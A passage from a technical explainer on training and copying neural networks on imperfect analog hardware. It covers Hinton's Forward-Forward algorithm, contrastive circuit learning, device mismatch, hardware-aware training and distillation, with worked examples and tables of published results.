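Hinton's algorithm gives each layer its own goal, so no error signal has to travel back from the output. It replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real examples (positive data) and one on examples with something wrong (negative data). For digit recognition, Hinton wrote a label into the first ten pixels of each image, using the correct label for positive data and an incorrect one for negative data.

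Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive data and weakly to negative data. The strength of its response is its goodness, usually the sum of the squares of its units' outputs, or activities, $y_j$. The layer's estimate of the probability that an example is positive is

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_j y_j^2 - \theta\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

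Suppose a layer has three units with activities 1.5, 0.5 and 1, and the threshold is 2. The goodness is 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5, which is 1.5 above the threshold, so $p = \sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$. If the example is positive, training should raise $p$ a little further. The change to the weight between input $x_i$ and unit $j$ is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = 2\varepsilon(1-p)\,y_jx_i$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an input of 1, the weight leading to the first unit rises by about 0.05. If the example is negative, $-p$ takes the place of $(1-p)$ and the same weight falls by about 0.25. This change is larger because 0.82 is a long way from the right answer for a negative example.

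The update uses only the input to the connection, the output of the unit, and one number shared by the whole layer. The formula assumes that each unit's output rises linearly with its input once the unit is active. If a chip's units responded differently, the formula would give updates of the wrong size, but their direction would still be right as long as a larger input always produced a larger output.

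Once the first layer has learned to respond strongly to positive data, a second layer that received its raw activities could separate positive from negative data just by measuring the total strength of its input, and would learn nothing new. So the algorithm normalises the activities before passing them on, dividing each by the length of the activity vector, $\sqrt{\sum_j y_j^2}$. The activities 1.5, 0.5 and 1 become 0.80, 0.27 and 0.53. Activities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 have a goodness of only 0.14, but after normalisation they become the same three numbers. The next layer therefore has to use the relative sizes of the activities. Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describe the whole procedure as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, instead of one network with many.

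The trained network classifies a new image by running once with each of the ten possible labels and choosing the label that gives the highest total goodness. A single pass with a neutral label is faster but less accurate.

In 2022 tests, all run in software, Forward-Forward did about as well as backpropagation on an easy task. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with four layers of 2,000 units misclassified 1.36% of the test images. Hinton gives about 1.4% as typical for backpropagation without techniques to prevent overfitting, and about 1.1% with them. Forward-Forward took 60 passes through the training data, compared with about 20 for backpropagation. It did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with test errors of 41–46% against 37–39% for backpropagation in similar networks. Its errors on the training images were also much higher,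 at 20–33% against 0–2%.

Forward-Forward's main advantage on unknown hardware is that it can train a network even when something unpredictable sits between two layers. If a chip scrambles the order of the first layer's outputs and distorts each one before they reach the second layer, backpropagation needs a description of those changes to send the error back through them. Forward-Forward doesn't, because the first layer's updates don't depend on anything that comes later, and the second layer learns from the altered inputs. The distortion must still preserve the information the second layer needs, and it must stay reasonably stable so that the second layer doesn't have to keep relearning.

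In *PhyFF* (2023), Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues adapted the algorithm to layers made from physical systems whose behaviour nobody had fully described. The review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) reports that related experiments succeeded with sound, microwaves and light, but says it is "far from clear" whether local learning can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

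Local goals also have the drawback that an early layer gets no information about which features later layers could use. Hinton tried treating a still image as a video with identical frames and feeding each layer's activity back to the one before it over several time steps. This gave a 1.31% error on MNIST, a modest improvement on a task that was already easy.

Local goals can also make random perturbation more practical. If each layer has its own loss, a training method can perturb one layer at a time, and the noise no longer grows with the number of layers. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used this combination to train networks, including a simulated optical one, with forward passes alone. The same method of estimating gradients failed with a single overall loss.

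### Letting a circuit carry its own error signal

Contrastive learning uses the physics of a circuit to work out how each component should change. The circuit first settles with only the inputs applied. The outputs are then nudged slightly toward the target, and the circuit settles again. Each adjustable component changes according to the difference between the two states at its own terminals.

The smallest example has two resistors in a row. One connects a 1-volt input to the output, and the other connects the output to ground at 0 volts. Both have a conductance of 1 (in any unit), so the output settles at 0.5 volts. The target is 0.6 volts. In the second state, the trainer holds the output at 0.51 volts, a tenth of the way there. Each conductance $g$ then changes by

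$$\Delta g = -\gamma\left[(\Delta v_{\text{nudged}})^2 - (\Delta v_{\text{free}})^2\right]$$

where $\Delta v$ is the voltage across the resistor and $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. The voltage across the first resistor falls from 0.5 to 0.49, so its conductance rises by $0.0099\gamma$. The voltage across the second rises from 0.5 to 0.51, so its conductance falls by $0.0101\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10$ the conductances become 1.099 and 0.899, and the output moves to 0.55 volts, halfway to the target. Neither resistor's update used the other's conductance.

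In a large network, the nudge spreads through all the components at once and changes each one's voltage according to how strongly that component affects the output. Abbott and Machta (2026) explain in *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* why these changes give the gradient. A circuit of resistors settles into the state that dissipates the least power given its inputs, and comparing two such states shows how the loss depends on each conductance. This version, equilibrium propagation, nudges the outputs with a small current, while coupled learning, the version in the example, holds them at a voltage.

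Researchers have built circuits that learn this way without a central processor. The one in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) has 32 self-adjusting connections between 16 points. It can't easily store its first state while settling into the second, so the experimenters build two copies of the network and hold one in each state, as *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks* (2025) describes. This brings back a form of the mismatch problem, because any manufacturing difference between the copies looks like a difference between the two states.

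A more basic limit is that the nudge has to travel backward through the circuit. Resistors let it through in both directions, but many useful components work in only one. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, compares tokens by multiplying signals together. A circuit that multiplies two voltages sends its result forward and blocks anything coming back. Abbott and Machta added components to carry the error past these blocks. In simulation, their circuit learned to find an earlier match for the last character in a short string and return a character near that match. They conjecture that no circuit made only of two-way interactions can learn such tasks efficiently.

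The method itself can handle fairly large image-recognition problems. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right category for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation. But the network ran on GPUs, and the researchers say it is unclear whether hardware could run this kind of network efficiently.

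### Learning with real devices and their flaws

The largest of the recent physical experiments used memristors, components whose conductance changes when they receive a voltage pulse. Renaudineau and colleagues trained networks of up to 8,064 memristors, or about 4,000 weights at the usual two per weight, to recognise four species of bear. The devices varied widely, and in some, repeated pulses barely lowered the conductance or even raised it. Forward-Forward still reached an average accuracy of 89.5%, against 90.0% for backpropagation on the same hardware, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Accurate digital training of the same network reached about 93.8%.

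Much of that system was digital. An ordinary pretrained network first reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and the memristors held only the two layers that classified them. Each weight was a physical conductance changed by pulses, but a computer read the conductances and did the multiplications. In a separate test with a single layer of weights, the chip also did the multiplications, but a computer still calculated the updates. Accuracy averaged 69.5%, compared with 93.3% in software.

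Many of the same researchers then tested a larger network in simulation. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) recorded how 2,457 real memory devices responded to thousands of pulses, and replayed those recordings in a simulated network of 6.79 million weights. Each update was a single fixed pulse, applied without checking its effect. The team also changed the definition of goodness, because a layer can score well on Hinton's version by responding strongly to everything. The new version rewards differences between neighbouring parts of an image, so a uniform response scores zero.

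On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the results depended on the type of device:

| Device type | Local rule: accuracy | Backpropagation: accuracy | Pulses per device (local rule / backpropagation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | 82.5% | 82.2% | 6.4 / 378 |
| Filamentary memristors (noisier) | 84.9% | 31.5% | 1,688 / 3,279 |

The local rule needed 59 times fewer pulses on phase-change memory, and on the noisier devices it learned where backpropagation largely failed. Dupuis and colleagues attribute this to faulty updates in later layers, which corrupt the error signals for earlier ones. With perfect devices, backpropagation did better, scoring 95.1% to the local rule's 93.6%, so the result favours local learning only when updates use few resources and are unreliable. Device flaws still lowered the local rule's score by about 11 percentage points on phase-change memory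 and about 9 on the memristors.

The new rule also depends on the spatial layout of an image, and gave no consistent benefit in networks without a spatial layout. It needs at least one group of units per category in every layer, which would be awkward for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, tried a language task, again in simulation. Their largest circuit had 13,664 adjustable transistors and chose the next token from a vocabulary of 122. It trained on 5,762 sentences about quantum mechanics that followed a fixed grammar. At the setting used in training, 94.8% of the sentences it generated were grammatical and 72.7% of its output was new. At a more cautious setting, every sentence was grammatical, but the share of new output fell to 57.2%.

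The circuit was far simpler than a small version of ChatGPT. It processed at most seven tokens at a time, and its inputs came from an existing digital language model that had already encoded the meanings of the words. Each of the 112 inputs connected directly to each of the 122 outputs, with no layers in between, so the experiment didn't test whether the nudge could train a deep language network. A smaller simulated circuit with 1,247 transistors classified 98.06% of simple digit images correctly, a little above the roughly 96% that standard linear methods reach.

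### The distance to a trillion weights

The experiments fall short of Hinton's $10^{12}$ weights by very different amounts, and the largest networks are all simulations.

| Experiment | Adjustable weights | What was physical | Times smaller than $10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adjusting circuit | 32 | Computation and learning | 31 billion |
| Renaudineau and colleagues | About 4,000 | Weights and changes to them | 250 million |
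| Pandey and colleagues | 13,664 | Nothing | 73 million |
| Dupuis and colleagues | 6.79 million | Nothing (replayed device measurements) | 150,000 |

Programmable analog arrays with about a million parameters already exist, so the physical learning experiments are small even compared with current chips. A larger array alone would not close the gap.

The largest recent simulation of analog training kept backpropagation. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) simulated transformers with up to 123.6 million parameters, about 8,000 times fewer than a trillion. Simulated analog arrays did the multiplications for both the forward and backward passes, while digital circuits calculated the gradient and stored small updates until they were large enough to apply as a pulse. The gradient needs digital precision because it is often the small sum of large numbers that nearly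 cancel. If two examples contribute +10.0 and −9.9, a 1% rounding error in either one is about as large as their sum, 0.1.

The simulated system didn't check what each pulse had done. If a pulse changed a weight by the wrong amount, the next forward pass used the wrong weight, and the next gradient could partly correct the error. The analog models had a higher loss than digital ones at every size, but improved with size almost as fast. Based on the fitted trends, ten times more parameters would cut the loss by about 41%, compared with 42% for digital training.

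If this works on real chips, a mortal model might not need Forward-Forward, because it could learn by backpropagation on its own imperfect arrays as long as the digital parts of the chip behaved predictably. But it would need the converters and digital gradient calculations that Hinton hoped to eliminate, and the method would not work on hardware whose wiring and curves are unknown.

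## Do weights learned on one device really fail on another?

A model usually loses accuracy when its weights are copied from one imperfect chip to another. In published tests, many of them simulated, the loss ranges from one or two percentage points to about forty. Researchers have often recovered much of it by measuring the new device or retraining briefly on it. Whether anyone can copy a mortal model depends mainly on how hard its device is to measure.

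### Mismatch, noise and drift

An analog chip never applies exactly the weight that its owner stored. For a single component, the difference looks roughly like this:

$$w_{\text{applied}} = m\,w_{\text{stored}} + d(t) + n$$

Here $m$ is a fixed factor left by manufacturing, $d(t)$ is a slow change over time, and $n$ is random noise that differs at every use.

Device mismatch, the factor $m$, makes a model mortal because training on one device compensates for that device's value of $m$, which other devices don't share.

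Noise can make both the original and the copy less accurate, but it affects them equally. It also makes copying harder, because it adds random error to every measurement of a device. Averaging 100 readings reduces that error only tenfold.

Drift can sharply reduce a model's accuracy even if the model never leaves its device. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe an optical network from their earlier work that should have recognised 99.0% of handwritten digits. A temperature change of 0.2°C cut that to 67.0%. Drift also makes any record of a chip's weights go out of date.

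Writing the weights adds another error, since a memory cell rarely lands exactly on the conductance that the programmer asked for. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) studies which conductances matter most to a network's accuracy, though none of them could be set directly. Programming the network produced a slightly different random version each time, so two copies of the same file would differ even on the same chip.

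Measuring a device is most useful when its mismatch is large compared with its noise, because one measurement then stays valid for many uses. *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2016) reports this pattern in artificial synapses on three chips. The circuits differed substantially from one another, but each behaved almost the same way in repeated trials, so an engineer could calibrate them in advance.

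The arrow-sorting chips that Raghav and colleagues built show the same pattern. Repeated runs on one chip varied with a standard deviation below 0.14 percentage points, much less than the differences between chips. For 90.3% of the test images, every chip gave the same answer as the software in every run. Each neuron compares two voltages, and in 89% of the cases where a neuron went wrong, the predicted difference between them was under 30 millivolts. Mismatch did little harm to this network because most of its comparisons weren't close.

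### A two-input example

Suppose a network has to output zero whenever its two inputs are equal. On a perfect device, weights of 1 and −1 would do this. Device A multiplies the first input by 1.2 and the second by 0.8, so training on it settles on weights of 0.833 and −1.25. When both inputs are 1, they cancel:

$$(1.2 \times 0.833) + (0.8 \times -1.25) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Device B multiplies the first input by 0.9 and the second by 1.1. With the same stored weights, its output is

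$$(0.9 \times 0.833) + (1.1 \times -1.25) = 0.75 - 1.375 = -0.625$$

The two applied weights are wrong by 25% and 37.5%, and both errors push the output in the same direction. The output should be zero, but it is more than half the size of either input.

An engineer who measures both devices can fix this. The engineer multiplies the stored weights by A's factors to recover the intended weights, 1 and −1, then divides those by B's factors to get 1.111 and −0.909. With these new weights, B's output returns to zero. Measuring B alone would be enough only if the engineer already knew the intended weights.

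Retraining can also correct the weights, without any measurement of the factors. The smallest change to the copied weights that brings B's output back to zero for this input gives 1.112 and −0.910, almost exactly the calculated correction. The close match is a coincidence of these numbers. In general, a network needs many examples to recover all its weights, and someone has to know the right answer for each example.

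The copy is physically possible here, but it requires knowing four numbers that are currently unknown, two for each device. A large network would have billions of such numbers, and some might depend on what neighbouring components are doing.

### Moving weights between devices

The tone-detecting circuit that Thompson evolved in the 1990s relied on physical effects that its configuration bits don't record, so it should be hard to transfer. Thompson suspected that it would fail on another chip of the same model, and tested this by loading the final population of 50 circuits into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old position lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score without any changes to it. After 100 more generations of evolution, performance was perfect again. At five seconds per test, that is about seven hours,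 compared with two to three weeks for the original experiment.

A different chip would have been a harder test, because two corners of one chip share a power supply, a temperature and a production batch. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, from separate batches and at different temperatures, so that no circuit could depend on the quirks of one chip.

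*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes a related test on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. Researchers tuned the settings that govern learning separately on three chips, then tried every set on every chip. In all nine combinations the chip learned to play a simple game, with similar results. The researchers moved only the settings, and each chip still learned its own weights. The experiment shows that a learning procedure tuned on one chip can work on another, which Hinton's proposal also requires.

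*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* gives a direct comparison between copying and relearning, in simulated circuits. In this 2026 study, researchers trained a network in software and copied its weights into circuits whose transistors switched on at slightly different voltages. The larger the typical difference, the more accuracy the copies lost:

| Mismatch between transistors | Accuracy with copied weights |
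|---|---|
| 1.3 millivolts | 93.3% |
| 3 millivolts | 86.7% (median of ten circuits) |
| 5 millivolts | 76.7% (median of ten circuits) |

The worst single circuit scored 53%. Part of the loss came from the last layer, where each circuit scaled the categories' scores by different amounts, much as devices A and B scaled their inputs. The researchers then retrained the four worst circuits, starting from the copied weights and using only gradients that each circuit produced itself. Their accuracy rose from 53–63% to 88–96%. The larger mismatches represented smaller transistors, so copying works worst on the cheap, dense hardware that Hinton wants.

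Weights learned on one device sometimes work on another. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) compares several ways of training a network before moving it to another memristor chip. Networks trained with imprecise memristor weights lost little accuracy in the move (under 2% for VGG-8, an image-recognition network), while those trained with ordinary high-precision arithmetic lost a lot.

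Xu and colleagues found the opposite for optical devices. In their simulations, networks trained with a particular device in the loop got worse by more when moved to another device than networks trained on a digital model did. The two results probably differ because the devices have different kinds of error. A memristor's writing errors change each time, so a network trained with them can't rely on any one of them, but a manufacturing difference stays the same throughout training, and the network adapts to it.

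### Training weights to survive the move

The simplest way to copy weights accurately is to write each cell, read it back and write it again until the value is close enough. This handles both random writing errors and mismatch in the cell itself, as long as the reading is accurate. It needs extra feedback circuits, and repeated writing wears out some kinds of memory.

A designer can also use only a few widely spaced conductance levels. Ulmann and colleagues describe systems that store about 4 bits per cell, or 16 levels, and spread more precise numbers over several cells. Each current may still be slightly off, but not by enough to confuse one level with another, so the stored number can be copied between chips without error. This regains part of the copyability of digital weights but gives up some of the density of analog storage.

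In hardware-aware training, developers simulate hardware errors while training a digital model, so that the weights tolerate any chip whose errors fall in the expected range. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) tested this on a very small network, with one hidden layer of eight neurons, copied onto many simulated memristor chips. With ordinary training, 83.5% of the copies classified four-fifths of the test examples correctly, compared with 95% with hardware-aware training. The simulated chips had failed components and interference between wires, and no test example was classified correctly on all of them.

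Xu and colleagues look for weights that tolerate errors of any kind. Their method minimises the loss $L$ together with its sensitivity to the device's control settings $\Theta$:

$$L + \alpha\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta} \right\rVert$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the sensitivity counts. Calculating the second term's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method first moves the settings a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original settings. This favours settings where small errors hardly change the loss.

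Xu and colleagues tested the new training method on a real 4-by-4 bank of microscopic optical rings. They measured how one ring responded to current and deliberately treated the others as identical, although they were not. The new method reduced the sharpest curvature of the loss from 746.8 with ordinary training to 1.17. Near a minimum, an error of size $\delta$ in the most sensitive direction raises the loss by about half the curvature times $\delta^2$. An error of 0.05 would add about 0.93 to the loss with ordinary training and about 0.0015 with the new method. The group reports that settings trained this way also work on other devices with slight manufacturing differences, without losing accuracy.

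*Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly, 2022) presents a more exact solution. The simulated chips multiply using many small optical blocks. Each block splits light between two paths, delays the light in one path by an adjustable angle, and recombines the two. The splitters should divide the light equally, but typical ones are off by 2%, which is enough to degrade a network severely if an engineer copies the angles unchanged to another chip.

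A faulty block can still do most of what a perfect block does. It loses only the results at the ends of the range, and it loses more of them as the fault gets worse. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore train a digital model whose blocks all have a specially chosen worst-case fault. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest error angle the factory allows, the trained network uses only results that a perfect block would produce with a delay angle $\theta$ in the range

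$$4\varepsilon \leq \theta \leq \pi - 4\varepsilon$$

Every chip within the factory's tolerance can produce these results. With splitters up to 10% off, five times the typical error, the range is still about 23° to 157°, out of a full 0° to 180°.

In simulations on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, networks trained this way did at least as well as networks on a design with extra corrective hardware. On Japanese characters, a harder task, they stayed within 1% of that design at errors up to 10%. The method reaches its limit at splitter errors of about 35%, where the range shrinks to a single angle.

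The multiplication that the network performs transfers exactly from chip to chip, but the angles that produce it differ on every chip. An engineer therefore has to measure each chip's faults or have the chip run a self-configuration procedure, though the network needs training only once. By the definition used for mortal models, only the stored settings are mortal, because the learned function can move to another chip.

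Researchers have also applied hardware-aware training to small language models. In the IBM project *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf language models fell short of 4-bit digital performance under the noise and limited precision of analog hardware. After retraining for those conditions, models including Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals. Training for imperfect hardware also made the weights more portable, since the team could convert the retrained models to run on low-precision digital chips.

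*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that such work had covered language models of only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Models that use only some of their weights for each token are typically much larger.

Later in 2026, Li, Wu and Chen adapted models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in simulation (*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*). They left the copied weights unchanged and trained a small addition to them, which is the product of two narrow tables of numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the tables might have 65,536 entries between them, 0.4% as many as the layer's 16.8 million weights. The researchers' refinements to this training lowered the models' loss under several kinds of analog noise. If a chip's errors are simple enough for such a small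 addition to correct, only those entries would have to be learned separately on each device.

How close a copy has to be depends on the network. *FCDC* (2026) includes a simulation of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, with all 22 of its layers running on noisy analog cells. The researchers tracked perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

| Noise per cell, as a share of its full range | Rise in perplexity |
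|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 2.5% | 29% |
| 3% | 60% |
| 4% | 439% |
| 6% | 21,200% |

Three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters also got sharply worse at 3.5% noise, even though only a quarter of each model ran on analog cells. These tests varied random noise, and fixed copying errors might have somewhat different effects. As a rough guide, though, a copy with errors of 1% might be nearly as good as the original, while one with errors of 5% might be useless.

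### Reading weights out of an analog array

All these methods start from a digital model. Copying a model that learned on its own device also requires reading out the weights. In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025) tried this on a real chip whose 16-by-16 array stores each weight as electric charge in a transistor.

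The obvious way to measure the weights is to switch on one input wire at a time and read the current through each cell. This measures each cell in isolation, but the cell applies a smaller weight in normal use. Stray electrical coupling with active neighbouring wires reduces its current, and a heavy total current lowers the voltage that drives it. Filippeschi and colleagues conclude that the "true" weight depends on context.

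They got better estimates of the weights by feeding the array 512 tiny images of digits, like those it would process in use, and calculating which weights best explained the outputs. Each image produced 16 outputs, so there were 32 outputs for each of the 256 weights. When the calculation assumed ideal multiplication, the typical prediction error was about 3.1% of the typical output. Including the voltage drop and the coupling between wires reduced the error to about 1.5%.

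The researchers knew the layout and could control every input and read every output of the array, advantages that somebody copying an unknown device might lack. Even so, they had to estimate one kind of stray coupling with a separate physical simulation, because the standard design software wrongly treated it as negligible. Their final model also used one median value for the amplifiers on all 16 columns, ignoring the differences between them.

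That last simplification makes the model less accurate for any one chip but more useful for copying weights between chips, because it describes effects that every chip of the same design shares. The team used the model to simulate larger networks. In one that classifies small colour photographs, the distortions raised the error by 22%, and retraining with the model recovered all the lost accuracy. The team did not test this on a physical chip large enough to hold the network.

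A software model fitted to one device can come closer to that device's real behaviour, but some effects are hard to capture. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes models built from measurements of individual analog chips. The models still differed from the chips in some ways, and the researchers came to suspect that timing and the order of operations mattered. Modelling a chip takes many more tests if its behaviour depends on what it did a moment earlier than if its components can be measured separately. The same work concludes that the most accurate way to expose a network to all of a chip's flaws is to include the chip itself in the training loop.

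### Is uncopyability physics or design?

Commenters in online discussions of Hinton's proposal have disagreed about whether mortal weights would be uncopyable. One objection is that copying them would be an engineering problem that a few hundred students and engineers could perhaps solve in a few years. A designer could add connections that read the signals between groups of layers, which would use little energy. An engineer could then send the same test inputs through the original and the copy, adjust the copy's first group of layers until its signals matched the original's, and repeat this for each later group in order.

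One commenter replied that a system that has learned to use its own errors will behave differently if only its internal state is copied, because the copy loses small details. But the commenter also expected copying followed by relearning to work well enough. Thompson's circuit supports both points, since it performed worse when it was moved and then recovered. The two sides disagree more about how exact a copy has to be than about what is possible.

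Physics does rule out a perfect copy. No two analog devices are identical, and noise limits how precisely anyone can measure them in a given time. Whether an adequate copy is practical depends on how many measurements it takes. Suppose a tester can take a billion readings a second and repeats each one 100 times to reduce noise. If every component behaves independently, the tester needs to measure each one once. If any component might affect any other, the tester also has to measure every pair:

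| Components | Measuring each component | Measuring every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 seconds | 14 hours |
| 100 million | 10 seconds | 16 years |
| 1 trillion | 28 hours | 1.6 billion years |

The first row is about the size of the largest programmable analog arrays, and the second is slightly more than the largest chips hold. Size alone would not make measurement impractical, even for a trillion weights, provided the tester can reach each component and the device doesn't drift much in 28 hours. If components affect only their immediate neighbours, as Filippeschi and colleagues assumed for their array, measurement takes only a few times longer. With unrestricted interactions, full measurement would become infeasible somewhere between a million and 100 million components.

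Engineers normally prevent such interactions. Thompson explains that they divide a system into parts they can understand separately and limit how those parts affect one another, because nobody could design with equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. These limits also make a device measurable. Hinton's proposal would relax them and remove many of the converters that engineers could use to read the signals inside.

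A manufacturer could make a learned network easier to copy by including test connections, known wiring and isolated components, but the device would then be larger and use more energy. So far, researchers have moved or read out weights mostly from chips that already have such features, so their success doesn't show that anyone could copy a large network from the kind of device Hinton imagined.

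## How could knowledge pass to a new device, and what is lost?

The owner of a mortal model can't usefully move its weights to a new device, but can still try to transfer the function they compute. As Hinton points out, someone with an image classifier wants the function that turns pixels into labels, not the particular weights that implement it on one chip. A new device can learn to approximate that function through distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. Developers have used distillation on digital models for more than a decade, mostly to make small models out of large ones. Those digital experiments are the main evidence about how well distillation might work between analog devices.

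### Learning from the teacher's wrong answers

The last layer of a classifier gives each category a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a softmax with an adjustable temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's score for category $i$. Suppose the teacher processes a photograph of a dog and produces scores of 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and −2 for car. Its probabilities depend on the temperature:

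| Temperature | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

A human would label the photograph only "dog", but the teacher's probabilities also indicate that this dog looks far more like a wolf than like a car. This information is part of how the teacher generalises to new pictures. At temperature 1, the probability for car is so close to zero that it hardly affects the student's training. A higher temperature raises small probabilities enough for the student to learn from the differences between them.

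The student has its own scores, which give probabilities $q_i(T)$ at the same temperature. Its loss is a weighted average of two parts:

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\,T^2\sum_i p_i \ln q_i(T)\; -\; \lambda \ln q_c(1)$$

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second part rewards the student for assigning probability to the correct category $c$, if it is known. Hinton and colleagues got their best results by giving the second part a much lower weight. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of raising the temperature, which shrinks the first part's influence on the student's weights by about that much. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

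Suppose the student's scores for dog, wolf and car on the same photograph are 4, 1 and 1. At temperature 4 its probabilities are 0.51, 0.24 and 0.24. The first part of the loss changes each score in proportion to $p_i - q_i$, so it raises the dog score a little (+0.05), raises the wolf score more (+0.10) and lowers the car score (−0.15). Training on the label alone would have lowered the wolf and car scores by equal amounts.

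### The founding experiments

The 2015 experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. On MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Hinton later used to test Forward-Forward, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels in any direction, which helps a network recognise a digit wherever it appears. The smaller network got much of that benefit without training on any shifted images.

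The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned something about 3s, because the teacher gave some 2s and 8s a small probability of being a 3. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because its score for that category was consistently too low. When the researchers added a constant to that score, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the constant using the test results, so the 98.6% somewhat overstates the student's accuracy. A student trained only on 7s and 8s did much worse, misclassifying 13.2% of all test images even after a similar correction.

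They also tested a speech recogniser with 85 million parameters. When trained on all the recordings, it classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly. With only 3% of the recordings, its accuracy was 44.5% when trained on ordinary labels and 57.0% when trained on a teacher's probabilities. The teacher had learned from all the recordings, so its probabilities gave the student most of the information missing from the smaller sample.

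### How the cost grows with size

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured distillation in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens of text. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured values. The teacher's size affected the student's loss only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

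Better teachers produced better students only up to a point, beyond which the teacher's outputs became too hard for the student to imitate and the student got worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap in learning ability between the two networks. A replacement device of the same design should have about the same ability as the old one, so the gap may matter less between mortal models than when a data-centre model teaches one in a household appliance.

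If the teacher already exists, the number of operations needed is roughly

$$C \approx 3F_S D + F_T D$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens and $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the operations that the student and the teacher need to process one token. The factor of three covers the student's training by backpropagation. When both networks are the same size, running the teacher adds a third to the cost of training the student.

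A common rule of thumb for training language models efficiently is 20 tokens per weight. A model with ten times as many weights therefore needs ten times as many tokens, each taking ten times as much work, so the total work rises a hundredfold. Hinton's trillion-weight network would need 20 trillion tokens. At the 10 tokens a second assumed earlier for a 5-watt device, one pass through them would take about 63,000 years. If the student needed only 3% of the data, as the speech recogniser nearly did, it would take 1,900 years. A digital developer would split the text among thousands of copies of the student and combine their weight changes, but a mortal device has no copies to share the work.

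The same 5 watts could run a billion-weight network at 10,000 tokens a second. It would need 20 billion training tokens, and one pass through them would take 23 days. Training takes longer than a single pass, so both figures are too low. Even so, teaching a small device looks feasible, but teaching a trillion-weight one at this speed doesn't.

The owner of a broken device may not need a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough data and computation, though the amount needed grows with the size of the student. An owner who has kept the original training data could therefore train the replacement from scratch, though this would probably take longer. Only what the old device had learned in use from data nobody recorded would be lost for good.

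### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A student may be as accurate as its teacher and still have learned a noticeably different function. If each classifies 90% of images correctly but they never misclassify the same image, they disagree on 20% of all images.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports experiments on over 4,000 trained models that tested how much of a teacher's behaviour passes to a student. In the main experiments, the student had the same design and starting weights as its teacher, so an exact match was possible in principle. The researchers compared these students with independently trained networks and with students whose "teacher" gave every category the same probability. That uninformative teacher often produced the largest gains in accuracy, so better accuracy after distillation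 is poor evidence that knowledge has passed, because softening the training targets can raise accuracy by itself.
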